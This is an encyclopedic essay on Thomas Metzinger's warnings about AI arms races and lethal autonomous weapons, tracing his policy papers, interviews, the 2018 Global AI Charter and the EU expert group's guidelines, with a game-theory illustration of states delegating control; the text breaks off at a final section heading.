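# Thomas Metzinger on AI arms races and autonomous weapons

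## Who Metzinger is and how his warnings began, 2015 to 2017

Thomas Metzinger, born in 1958, is a German philosopher of mind and professor emeritus at the Johannes Gutenberg University of Mainz. He made his name with the claim that nobody has a self or a soul. On his account, people have only a "self-model", a picture the brain builds of the person it belongs to, which the person mistakes for the real thing. According to the biographical note printed with *Der Evolution ist ja egal, ob wir glücklich sind* (2017), an interview in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, he had by then worked on artificial intelligence for more than a quarter of a century and also directed a research unit for neuroethics. His interest in AI ethics came largely from his interest in consciousness. A machine with a conscious self-model might be able to suffer, and Metzinger wanted a moratorium on research that could produce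 one. His warnings about arms races and weapons date from the same years, though at first he gave them much less space.

In an AI arms race, states compete for military advantage through AI, and each side's advances push the other to move faster. In a race to the bottom, safety standards fall because research and investment can move to whichever country or firm has the weakest ones. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS.

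People often treat the commercial race and the military race as one, and Metzinger does the same in his early texts. In the commercial race, a company skips a costly safety test because a rival would otherwise reach the market first, or a laboratory moves abroad to escape a strict regulator. A government can in principle stop domestic companies from skipping tests by binding them all to the same rule. In the military race, the competitors are governments, and no higher authority can enforce a rule on them. The slower side also fears defeat, which is much worse than losing a market.

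### The 2015 policy paper

Metzinger's warnings began with *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German discussion paper dated 12 November 2015. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) wrote it for the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Thomas Metzinger* lists him as a co-founder of the foundation's German branch. He was the last of the paper's six authors, and four of the others worked for the foundation. Eight professors, most of them AI researchers, backed its main points. Metzinger put his name to the whole paper, though the text doesn't show which sentences he wrote.

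Most of the paper is about driverless cars, unemployment, superintelligence and machines that suffer. Its argument about competition is that a developer who stops to analyse risks spends money and loses time, while a rival who skips the analysis gets ahead. Mannino and colleagues saw such economic incentives already at work. They wrote that these, together with military incentives, create a climate in which a dangerous arms race is almost certain and the safety of research gives way to faster progress and lower costs.

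Mannino and colleagues argued that a ban on all risky AI research would be impracticable, because the research would quickly move to countries with lower safety standards. They added that even the threat of leaving could start a race to the bottom, since a government that fears losing an industry may soften its rules in advance.

The remaining option was international cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the Effective Altruism Foundation's English summary, uses as its model CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many states run jointly. It argues that such coordination would encourage shared research and hopefully minimize the risk of a technological arms race. The foundation has since marked the summary as out of date.

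The near-certainty is the weakest part of this. The recommendation that contains it gives no historical case, model or reference, and it uses one German word, *Wettrüsten*, both for firms cutting costs and for armies seeking an advantage. The argument against a ban also counts against another of the paper's proposals, that governments oblige manufacturers to spend more on safety, because the added cost would give firms some reason to move too, though less than a ban would. Metzinger and his co-authors did not estimate how much research would leave. CERN shows that states can share research in a field where none of them expects the results to produce a weapon, but it is poor evidence that they would share research where they do expect one.

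Weapons come up only briefly, in a comparison with the stock market. On 6 May 2010, trading programs on American exchanges interacted unexpectedly, and some major shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value within minutes before returning to their earlier prices. Mannino and colleagues wrote that such a recovery would be less likely with military applications. They also endorsed a safeguard proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that experts should be able to follow and predict an AI system's actions early enough to react and veto them. This is close to what later debates call human control, meaning a person's real ability to judge, approve or stop a particular use of force.

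They cited a report in *Der Spiegel* for the military half of the comparison. It covered an open letter against autonomous weapons that AI researchers had published earlier in 2015. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, was one of the letter's thousands of signatories. Häggström (2017) quotes its central passage in *Do not obey in advance*, a page of blog entries. The signatories argued that a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead, and they expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they argued, autonomous weapons don't need rare and expensive materials, so every large army could mass-produce them cheaply. In time the weapons would reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.

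The letter and the policy paper emphasized different risks. The signatories worried mainly that too many weapons would end up in too many hands. Mannino and colleagues made a general remark about technology in the wrong hands, but their military worry was malfunction, with fast systems interacting in ways that nobody intended. Metzinger developed the worry about malfunction in his own name two years later.

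### Weapons in the interviews of 2016 and 2017

He first mentioned weapons in 2016, in a conversation with Pieper and Supp of *Der Spiegel* mostly about virtual reality. He said that new research always has some military use, and that advances in weapons that work at a distance had let people kill more efficiently than ever without seeing their victims die. He then imagined what he called virtual suicide attacks, in which an attacker slips virtually into a drone, couples its body image to his own self-model, creeps up on the victim and blows himself up.

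The idea is grim, but it has little to do with autonomous weapons. It involves a human bound more tightly to the machine than any drone pilot, and Metzinger did not mention an arms race. His answer to another question, about conscious machines, is closer to his later position. Asked whether people would build whatever they could, he said he hoped not, but that one could not rely on it.

The argument about autonomous weapons appears in the interview with Der Tagesspiegel of 3 September 2017. Drones, Metzinger said there, would soon be so fast and so intelligent that it would no longer make sense to ask an officer in the middle of a fight. An arms race begins, and at some point the systems have to react to one another independently. He recalled the crash of 2010 and wondered what losses a "military flash crash" would produce. (He had the money vanishing within seconds. The 2015 paper, more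 accurately, has minutes.)

He described this in only a few sentences, so the steps between them have to be filled in. An officer takes some seconds to read a situation and decide. As long as both sides wait for their officers, the delay puts neither at a disadvantage. Once one side stops waiting, the other starts losing engagements if it still waits, so it stops too. Fear of being slower is enough to cause this, even if neither side wants machines that decide over life and death. Eventually, programs that enemies wrote in secret, and that nobody could test against each other, are first used against each other in combat. The veto that Mannino and colleagues had asked for in 2015 requires time to use it, and this kind of competition removes that time.

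Just before this passage, Metzinger had said more generally that handing autonomy over to machines was historically unique. The deeper problem, he said, was that each step might be rational, even ethically required, while the development as a whole slipped out of control.

The speed argument seems strongest where machines fight machines, such as drone against drone or missile against interceptor, because a few seconds can decide the outcome. It is weaker for a planned strike on a building or a particular person, where the attacker usually has time to ask someone. Metzinger did not make this distinction in 2017, and he did not specify what he meant by "soon". The comparison with the stock market probably understates his case, since an exchange can halt trading when prices swing wildly, while two armies at war have no comparable authority above them to halt the fighting.

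These warnings do not depend on superintelligence. In the same interview, Metzinger said it was completely absurd to think that robots were about to build factories on their own and lock people up in reservations.

Asked whether robotics would need something like a global code of ethics, Metzinger said yes, but added that the big players would clearly ignore it, just as the United States ignored the International Criminal Court. One reason they might, he said, was that the very rich and their analysts could see that the countries that now managed the transition to AI would leave the others behind for good. A government that believes this has a strong motive to hurry, even if it has signed a code of ethics.

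### The Brussels workshop of October 2017

About six weeks later, Metzinger argued in Brussels for a code of just this kind. On 19 October 2017 the European Parliament's committee on Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), which advises members on new technology, held a workshop on whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI. Boucher and Lawrie (2017) summarised it for the Parliament in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened with a lecture on long-run measures of human wellbeing, from which he concluded that humanity is making progress and has every reason to be optimistic. Four panellists followed. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, held that AI will never have the general intelligence it would need to threaten humanity. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, wanted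 people to think about how to shape the technology to get the benefits and limit the problems. Häggström argued that even small and poorly understood chances of disaster deserve attention if the disaster is grave enough.

Metzinger declined to choose between optimism and pessimism and spoke instead about rational risk management. Drawing on a policy paper, he called for international cooperation and a global code of ethics, so that controversial research would not move to countries with fewer ethical scruples. This repeated the relocation argument of 2015. However, Boucher and Lawrie give research on artificial consciousness as the example, and they report no remark by him about weapons.

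Much of the debate was about superintelligence. Four days later, Häggström (2017) discussed Pinker's and Bentley's views on the subject in a blog post, *On Tegmark's Life 3.0*, but left out weapons. The panellists later set out their positions at more length in *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), where Häggström used part of his chapter to answer a remark by Pinker about killer robots.

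According to Häggström, Pinker argued that only a madman would build anything as horrible as a swarm of robots designed to attack people whom they recognise by their faces. He added that madmen have no opportunity to do so, because engineering is now done by large collaborations rather than solitary geniuses. This account is short and comes from an opponent, so it may not do Pinker justice. He may have meant that a project with hundreds of engineers has hundreds of people who could refuse, object or talk to a journalist. The swarm resembles the one in a well-known short film featuring the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots released that film only in November, after the workshop.

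Häggström replied that this ignores how arms races and the military-industrial complex work. States have been developing comparably horrific weapons for more than seventy years, through large collaborations rather than lone madmen. The most famous is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear bombs. He saw no reason for such efforts to stop suddenly. He called Pinker's view irrational optimism, meaning confidence in a good outcome that the evidence does not support. He repeated the argument in a Swedish book published by Fri Tanke in 2021, where he placed the military AI race among the down-to-earth questions, which arise from present technology and need no breakthrough to human-level AI.

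Häggström is right on this narrow point. Pinker's argument requires that the need for large teams be an obstacle to making terrible weapons, but the Manhattan Project used a large team to build the atomic bomb. Many of its members were sane, some were brilliant, and they worked on the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. If anything, we should expect large teams in an arms race, since a state, unlike a madman, can pay for one. Pinker's argument keeps some force against the fear that a lone terrorist could design a swarm from scratch. But it doesn't answer the open letter of 2015, in which the terrorist buys a weapon that some army has mass-produced. The Manhattan Project cannot show, however, that a race in autonomous weapons is bound to happen, or that states could not agree to stop one.

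Brundage wrote in his chapter that states might quarrel over who gains more from AI and end up in conflict, losing sight of the much larger gains open to all of them. He thought AI could become a new generation of weapons, or help to make one, but could also help negotiators reach ambitious agreements to ban such uses. He knew of no reason why the political difficulties could not be overcome.

Metzinger made neither the madman argument nor the reply to it, but both bear on his position. His arguments of 2015 and 2017 assume only that officers don't want to lose and firms don't want to be late, so an assurance that most engineers are sane does not weaken them. Häggström's example gives him the historical case that the 2015 paper lacked, at least for the claim that military competition can drive large groups of reasonable people to build terrible things. It does not resolve the difficulty Metzinger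 himself had raised in September, that the strongest states would ignore a global code. He nevertheless proposed one, a Global AI Charter, in his chapter of the Parliament's volume.

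## The 2018 charter and its argument against an arms race

Metzinger's chapter came out on 26 March 2018 in the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (Bentley et al., 2018), the English original of the collection by the four Brussels panellists. The chapter is a set of fifteen recommendations to the European Union rather than a draft treaty. It covers five problem domains: the race to the bottom in safety standards, the AI arms race, artificial consciousness (where he wanted a moratorium), threats to social cohesion such as mass unemployment, and research ethics. In his introduction, Metzinger wrote that politicians had to act because otherwise a small number of people, large private companies and military institutions would set the values that guide AI.

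Metzinger (2018) published a shorter English version, *Fifteen Recommendations*, the same year in *Whither Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), Wolff's collection of papers from a public debate held in Brussels that July. *Fifteen Recommendations* keeps the full list but omits much of the reasoning, including the argument about weapons, which appears only in the Parliament's version.

### The race to the bottom

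Metzinger began with the problem he thought least likely to be solved. As in 2015, he argued that competition drives research into countries with "low safety standards and low political transparency". He now concluded that standards can work only with a "binding commitment to certain rules by all countries" that carry out the research or invest in it.

He compared this with tax evasion by corporations and trusts. A company can report its profits wherever the tax is lowest, so a government that raises its rate risks losing revenue to one that doesn't. The incentive is similar, but profits are much easier to move than research because an accountant can shift them on paper, without relocating researchers and computers.

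The claim that only universal rules work also seems too strong for commercial AI. The EU can bar a product no matter where the company developed it, so a firm that wants European customers has to meet European standards even if it moves abroad. But this power doesn't extend to accidents in foreign laboratories or to weapons that the United States or China builds for its own forces. Metzinger's argument for universal rules is therefore strongest for military AI, where governments are least willing to accept them.

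His first three recommendations were:

- **Recommendation 1:** "The EU should immediately develop a European AI Charter."
- **Recommendation 2:** At the same time, it should start a political process and "lead the development of a Global AI Charter".
- **Recommendation 3:** The EU should invest in "systematically strengthening international cooperation and coordination". It should minimise "strategic mistrust", and countries can define what they have in common "via maximally negative scenarios".

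A maximally negative scenario is an outcome so bad that every government wants to avoid it. A war that two automated arsenals start by accident would be an example, though Metzinger gave none at this point.

Metzinger thought international cooperation could in principle prevent the race to the bottom, but that existing incentives made this very unlikely. The EU, which he was asking to oversee the race, was also competing in it and had such incentives too. Wolff notes in the preface to the Frankfurt volume that the European Commission announced in April 2018 that it wanted investment in AI research and innovation to reach at least 20 billion euros by the end of 2020.

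### How human control becomes a disadvantage

Metzinger called the arms race "the most urgent set of issues" and gave it only a slightly better chance of a solution. He wrote that preventing a race, for example between China and the United States, was in the interest of EU citizens, but that it might already be too late and European influence was limited. He had some reason to be pessimistic. Schörnig (2018) recalled in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military* that Vladimir Putin had told Russian school students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world", and that the Chinese government had predicted in a published plan that China would lead the field by 2030.

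Metzinger's argument extends his earlier remark to Der Tagesspiegel about officers who are too slow for their own drones. As autonomous weapons act and react in ever shorter times, it becomes rational to hand more and more human autonomy over to them. Eventually, they may create military situations in which it is rational to give up human control almost entirely.

As in the 2017 interview, each step is rational for the side that takes it, even if the outcome is bad for both. Control also passes from the operator to the weapon gradually. An operator might at first approve every shot, later have a few seconds to veto one, and later still only choose the area in which the weapon may find and attack targets. Each change looks small and responds to something the enemy has done, so a government may never explicitly decide to abolish human control.

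Metzinger added that if humanity is forced into an arms race at this technological level, the race may become autonomous and resist political intervention. "Autonomous" here describes the historical process, not machines taking over. Presumably he meant that once each side plans mainly in response to the other, no government can end the race on its own.

History only partly supports this fear. In 1987, decades into their arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, so political leaders could still intervene when they wanted to. But the treaty collapsed in 2019, so such interventions may not last. Metzinger wrote only that a race "may" escape political control, and the evidence doesn't justify a stronger claim.

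### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Metzinger thought an AI arms race would be harder to prevent than the development and spread of nuclear weapons, because most of the relevant research does not take place in public universities. His stated reason is odd, since the decisive work on the atomic bomb also took place outside open university departments, in a secret government programme.

The comparison works better with governments in place of universities. Governments ran the nuclear weapons laboratories and controlled the uranium and plutonium, so a government could end a bomb project by ordering it to stop. Private companies do much of the leading AI research, mostly for civilian customers, and software that recognises pedestrians for a car can also help a drone find soldiers. To stop this research, a government would have to interfere with a large part of its own economy.

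There is probably a better reason, which Metzinger did not give. According to the *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) from the Federation of German Scientists (VDW), nuclear rivals could never rely on mutual trust. Their ability to check on each other and to destroy each other restrained them. Autonomous weapons weaken both restraints. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. A drone attack also doesn't put the attacker at risk of annihilation, as a nuclear attack does.

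The nuclear powers made agreements while they still deeply mistrusted each other, because they could check compliance. If nobody can check whether a weapon needs human approval, agreements depend much more on friendlier relations, which makes the call to minimise mistrust more important.

Metzinger's recommendations on the arms race were:

- **Recommendation 4:** Within its borders, the EU should "ban all research on offensive autonomous weapons", and it should pursue international agreements.
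- **Recommendation 5:** The EU should pay for research into "the maximum degree of autonomy for intelligent systems" that seems ethically and legally acceptable, but only for "purely defensive military applications".
- **Recommendation 6:** Internationally, the EU should use every diplomatic and political instrument it has in "a major initiative to prevent the emergence of an AI arms race".

The idea of stopping an arms race at the research stage is older than the debate on AI. In a study of the nuclear arms race, the peace researcher Marek Thee argued that military technology itself drives armament, and he proposed restricting funding for military research and development. Stopping weapons at this stage is attractive because no army or manufacturer yet has a weapon to defend. But the proposed ban is hard to reconcile with Metzinger's own argument about relocation. If strict rules drive research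 abroad, a European ban would drive weapons research abroad too, probably to countries with fewer scruples. Metzinger would have to answer that the ban is only a first step toward agreements with all other countries. Without those agreements, the ban would keep Europe out of weapons research but do little to slow the race.

### Can offensive and defensive weapons be separated?

In Recommendations 4 and 5, Metzinger proposed banning offensive systems and giving public money to defensive ones, but he did not say how to tell them apart.

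At the research stage, it is often impossible to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An interceptor that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles both have to detect objects, decide which are hostile, follow them and choose when to fire. Schörnig mentions a German frigate that can track more than 1,000 airborne targets at once, up to 400 kilometres away. The tracking works the same way whether the captain wants to protect a convoy or attack one. Even a system that can only defend may help an aggressor, since a state with good defences has less to fear from retaliation.

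Lawmakers have mostly looked for other dividing lines. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), adopted by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions, distinguishes weapons by whether a human has meaningful control when they select and attack a target. The Parliament's *Motion for a resolution* (2018), a proposal that differs from the adopted text, distinguishes them mainly by their targets. It would not class systems that protect troops and civilians against incoming missiles, munitions and aircraft as lethal autonomous weapons, but it would still require a human decision before such a system fired on an aircraft with people in it.

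The EU later wrote a mixture of these ideas into law. According to Article 36 (2024), a British organisation that works on limiting weapons, the 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund for military research was the first binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The clause it quotes bars the fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans without the possibility of meaningful human control, but makes an exception for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes".

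Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a single standard of human control for every weapon, because milder control may be enough for certain defensive systems and for others that operate in very limited environments. A battery that fires at incoming rockets is very different from a weapon that searches for targets of opportunity in a town full of civilians. This seems right, and it makes part of Recommendation 5 defensible. A rocket has nobody on board and leaves the defenders only seconds to respond, so requiring human approval could lead to deaths without preventing any.

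Defensive autonomy also feeds the arms race. If one side's interceptors start to fire automatically, the other side needs faster missiles, or swarms that coordinate their own attack, and those in turn call for faster interceptors. Metzinger's argument about reaction times applies to missile defence more than to almost anything else, yet this is where he wanted the EU to fund as much autonomy as ethics and law would allow. A line between weapons that attack people and weapons that stop projectiles would be clearer than his, but it would not stop this cycle either.

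### A worked example

Whether his other remedies could stop it depends on why each side gives up human control. A simple game, which is not Metzinger's and uses invented numbers, illustrates this. Two states each choose whether to keep human control over their weapons or delegate it to machines. In each pair of numbers, the first is a state's own result and the second is the other state's. Higher numbers are better.

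| | Other side keeps control | Other side delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Delegate** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating brings a state 4 points instead of 3 if the other side keeps control, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side also delegates. Because delegating always brings one point more, both states delegate and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept control. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

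Trusting the other side does not remove the incentive to delegate. Let *p* be the probability that the other side keeps control. Keeping control is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average, and delegating is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Delegating is worth one point more whatever *p* is, so a state does better by delegating even if it is certain that its rival will keep control.

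A second version of the game changes two numbers. Mutual control is now worth 4 to each side, and a state that delegates alone gets only 3, perhaps because its generals worry about what their own machines might do.

| | Other side keeps control | Other side delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep control** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Keeping control is now worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and delegating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so keeping control is better when *p* is above one half. A state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 40 per cent expects 2.2 from keeping control and 2.4 from delegating, so it delegates. At 60 per cent the figures are 2.8 and 2.6, and it keeps control. This is an assurance game, in which neither side wants to exploit the other but suspicion alone can still leave both with the bad result.

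Reducing mistrust, as Recommendation 3 proposes, is therefore enough in the assurance game if it raises *p* above one half on both sides. It is never enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs have to change. A treaty would change them if inspectors reliably caught every state that delegated and the penalty lowered that state's payoff by more than one point.

The half of Recommendation 3 about maximally negative scenarios may matter more than the half about trust. If American and Chinese generals came to believe that automated forces could start a war by accident, being the only side to delegate control would look less attractive, and a prisoner's dilemma could turn into an assurance game. The "military flash crash" Metzinger described in 2017 is one such scenario. But he did not say in the charter which of these games he thought the great powers were in, and his remark that giving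 up control becomes rational is consistent with both.

A European ban on its own changes neither game for the United States and China, because it leaves their payoffs as they were and gives neither country a new reason to expect restraint from the other. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", though it allows that one state may disarm a little to draw others into doing the same. This works best when rivals fear the state that moves first, and neither the United States nor China was arming mainly against the EU. Metzinger's programme therefore depends almost entirely on its international parts.

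The game leaves out a lot, most importantly time and differences in strength. Wilmes and van Waas (2024) included both in the simulation they built for *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, in which a dominant power and a rising one compete in autonomous forces.

### Schörnig's account of the same cycle

Niklas Schörnig of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt described almost the same mechanism in his chapter on military AI, published in the Frankfurt volume that also contains Metzinger's short version. Computers and networks speed up battle, so commanders have to decide faster and with more data. To be able to decide at all, they hand more of the process to computers, which speeds up battle again. Schörnig called this a "vicious cycle of acceleration" and noted that arms control had often aimed to slow critical processes down.

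Schörnig's cycle covers more cases than Metzinger's because it does not require an autonomous weapon. A general who personally orders every strike, but has two minutes to do so and relies on a computer's summary of the situation, is already part of it. Schörnig worried that such a general can no longer assess a crisis critically, and that the computer may fail or be manipulated under these conditions. If he is right, much of the acceleration would continue even under a perfect worldwide ban on autonomous weapons.

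Schörnig was more hopeful than Metzinger about what AI could do for arms control. He argued that it can help inspectors find breaches faster and more accurately, and so deter cheating. His examples were trade data that contain clues to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and ground-penetrating radar that finds landmines. Better detection would help in a prisoner's dilemma because it makes secret delegation riskier. But his examples all involve physical traces, such as a shipment or a mine. Whether a drone waits for permission to fire depends on its software, and he did not explain how AI would help inspectors check that.

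Schörnig also reported disagreements that Metzinger's chapter does not mention. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Russia considered it too early to discuss a ban. The United States thought such weapons might improve compliance with the law of war. Critics replied that a computer cannot apply that law's basic principles, such as proportionality, and that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is ethically untenable.

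The American view complicates Metzinger's argument, because a government that expects autonomous weapons to spare civilians will see some benefit in giving up human control. But it doesn't refute him, since the American claim is about single strikes and his is about what happens when two automated forces meet. A weapon could hit fewer civilians each time it fires and still make wars harder to stop. Schörnig listed the advantages of military AI, but he still wanted governments to redouble their efforts to negotiate a ban and to involve the industry figures who had spoken out against autonomous weapons, writing that this "would be worth a try".

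## Autonomous weapons in the EU expert group, 2018 to 2021

About three months after the charter came out, Metzinger got a chance to bring some of it into European policy. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence with 52 members. He joined it as the representative of the European University Association, an organisation of some 800 universities. The Commission wanted two non-binding documents from the group: ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment.

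### The red lines

According to *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members of the group, Metzinger's work there began with the task of defining red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. He shared the task with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, the automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

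The list seems to have gone further than the charter on weapons. The charter's Recommendation 4 would have banned research only on offensive autonomous weapons, but Klöver and Fanta mention no such limit in describing the list.

Metzinger said that the industry members then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document. The final guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, attributed the deletion of "red lines" to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

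At least part of this happened before the public consultation began. The law firm Freshfields, which took part in some of the group's workshops, described a leaked draft in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. That draft contained a list of "Red Lines for the application of AI", which "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft that the group published for consultation on 18 December 2018, the corresponding list was titled "Critical concerns raised by AI".

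The make-up of the group helps to explain this. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobby associations brought the industry total to 26, exactly half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives a more favourable account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She points out that the group had to adopt its documents by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. But a consensus rule also allows a minority to block a text. The group could vote if consensus failed, though this would hardly have helped Metzinger, since industry held half the seats.

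Industry does not explain every cut, however. The group also removed a section on long-term risks such as conscious machines. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, both academics, had threatened to leave if it stayed. Smuha also reports that divisions on the most controversial points often did not follow the members' professional backgrounds.

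Metzinger complained that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles, which is wrong if taken literally. Smuha quotes a passage from the final guidelines stating that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". The guidelines also state that if developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form.

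Still, an absolute principle constrains developers less than a red line, which names the forbidden use and so leaves little to argue about. Developers judge for themselves whether a product violates a principle, so the manufacturer of an autonomous weapon can agree that human dignity is absolute but deny that the weapon violates it.

The rules allowed Metzinger, like any member, to refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but all 52 members signed. The first page of the guidelines notes, though, that members may not agree with every statement in them.

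### What the group wrote about weapons

Although the red lines disappeared, the draft guidelines, the final guidelines and the policy recommendations all deal with autonomous weapons. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) has a subsection on them, which seems to combine two sources. The description of the weapons, from missiles that select their targets to learning machines that decide "whom, when and where to fight", follows the European Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018 almost word for word. The warning is very close to Metzinger's charter. The group wrote that such weapons can lead to "an uncontrollable arms race on a historically unprecedented level" and create military situations in which people give up control almost entirely. Metzinger may well have drafted this part, though the document does not credit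 individual authors.

The draft omits his reason for expecting this. In the charter, governments give up control because keeping it has become a disadvantage in combat. A reader of the draft learns that an arms race is possible, but not why a government that doesn't want such weapons would join it.

The draft also has a sentence in favour of the weapons, stating that they can reduce collateral damage in an armed conflict, for example by "saving selectively children". The group introduced its list of critical concerns with a notice that its members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were.

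The European Parliament's resolution was firmer. Parliament called for a common EU position before a United Nations meeting in November 2018 and stressed the need to prevent the production of any lethal autonomous weapon that lacks human control over selecting and attacking targets. It also noted that EU forces did not operate any such weapons, so a ban would not have required them to give any up. It mentioned badly written code and cyberattacks in connection with malfunction. Metzinger's "military flash crash" is a different danger, because it requires no fault in either side's weapons.

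A resolution of this kind expresses the Parliament's opinion and does not bind the member states. Their governments would have had to agree unanimously to adopt a common position on weapons.

The group received more than 500 comments on the draft before it presented the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. Lethal weapons had been among the most controversial subjects, according to Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. The group still kept the warnings about an arms race, the loss of human control and malfunction, and again declared support for the Parliament's resolution, but it deleted the remark about collateral damage. The final text is therefore slightly stricter on weapons than the draft, although the group moved the list of concerns from the first chapter to a collection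 of examples at the end.

By supporting the resolution, the group endorsed the Parliament's demand for negotiations on a binding ban, but it did not state that demand in its own words. The guidelines contain no instruction for companies to stay out of weapons research.

The second document, the European Commission's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), followed on 26 June. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by a Dutch organisation, includes the recommendation that governments should "monitor and restrict the development of automated lethal (cyber) weapons". *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*, published by COMECE, the commission of the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, reports that the expert group wanted member states to take part in the international debate on restricting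 these weapons. It adds that the group invited military and civilian scientists to discuss a possible moratorium on developing offensive ones.

This is much weaker than the ban on research that Metzinger wanted, since a debate about a possible moratorium commits nobody to stopping. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* simplified this when it reported that the experts spoke out against lethal weapons. The recommendations did, however, address governments, which can stop a weapons programme, whereas the guidelines mainly addressed developers and users of AI.

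The term "red lines" also returned in June. According to *An EU Approach to AI*, a commentary from the Dublin think tank IIEA, the group called on stakeholders to "define red lines" that would safeguard fundamental rights. Metzinger and Bergmann had already defined such lines.

### Ethics washing and "the best in the world"

Metzinger accused companies of ethics washing, by which he meant holding ethical debates to delay or prevent binding law, so that they could keep their business model for longer. He thought politicians sometimes did the same, putting on a "theatre of ethics" in place of regulation. He did not coin the term "ethics washing", for which Smuha cites a 2018 essay by Ben Wagner.

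In an article for Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". Extracts appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and argued that good, robust AI would make an unscrupulous government more effective at behaving badly. But he also called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject" and wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

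In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) quotes more of Metzinger's praise. Metzinger found the legal basis in European fundamental values excellent and the selection of abstract principles at least acceptable. But he thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Häggström had worked with him on some passages towards the end, without success, and shared his disappointment.

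Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the guidelines could only be the first draft of a global agreement, which would have to include China and the United States. In Der Tagesspiegel, however, he called Donald Trump's America "morally discredited to the bone", ruled out China as a source of serious ethical discussion, and said Europe would have to develop the red lines alone. He may have meant that Europe should write the text and the other two sign it later, but he gave neither country a reason to sign.

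His moral judgement of the two countries matters less for an agreement on weapons than he suggested. Rivals can limit a weapon because both fear it, even if they share no ethical views. The charter had included a similar idea, that countries should start from the outcomes they all want to avoid.

The evidence for ethics washing is mixed. In November 2018 the group interrupted its discussion of possible laws because it feared the guidelines would be late, and Klöver and Fanta note that this suited Digitaleurope and its member companies. But the Commission had given the group only nine months to write the guidelines, and that deadline explains the interruption without any plan by industry. In its June recommendations, the group also asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021, two years after the guidelines. If companies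 were using the debate to prevent regulation of civilian AI, they failed, though they may have gained time.

The charge fits autonomous weapons less well, because the Commission was not preparing an EU law on weapons that a debate could delay.

### The missing weapons and the arms lobby

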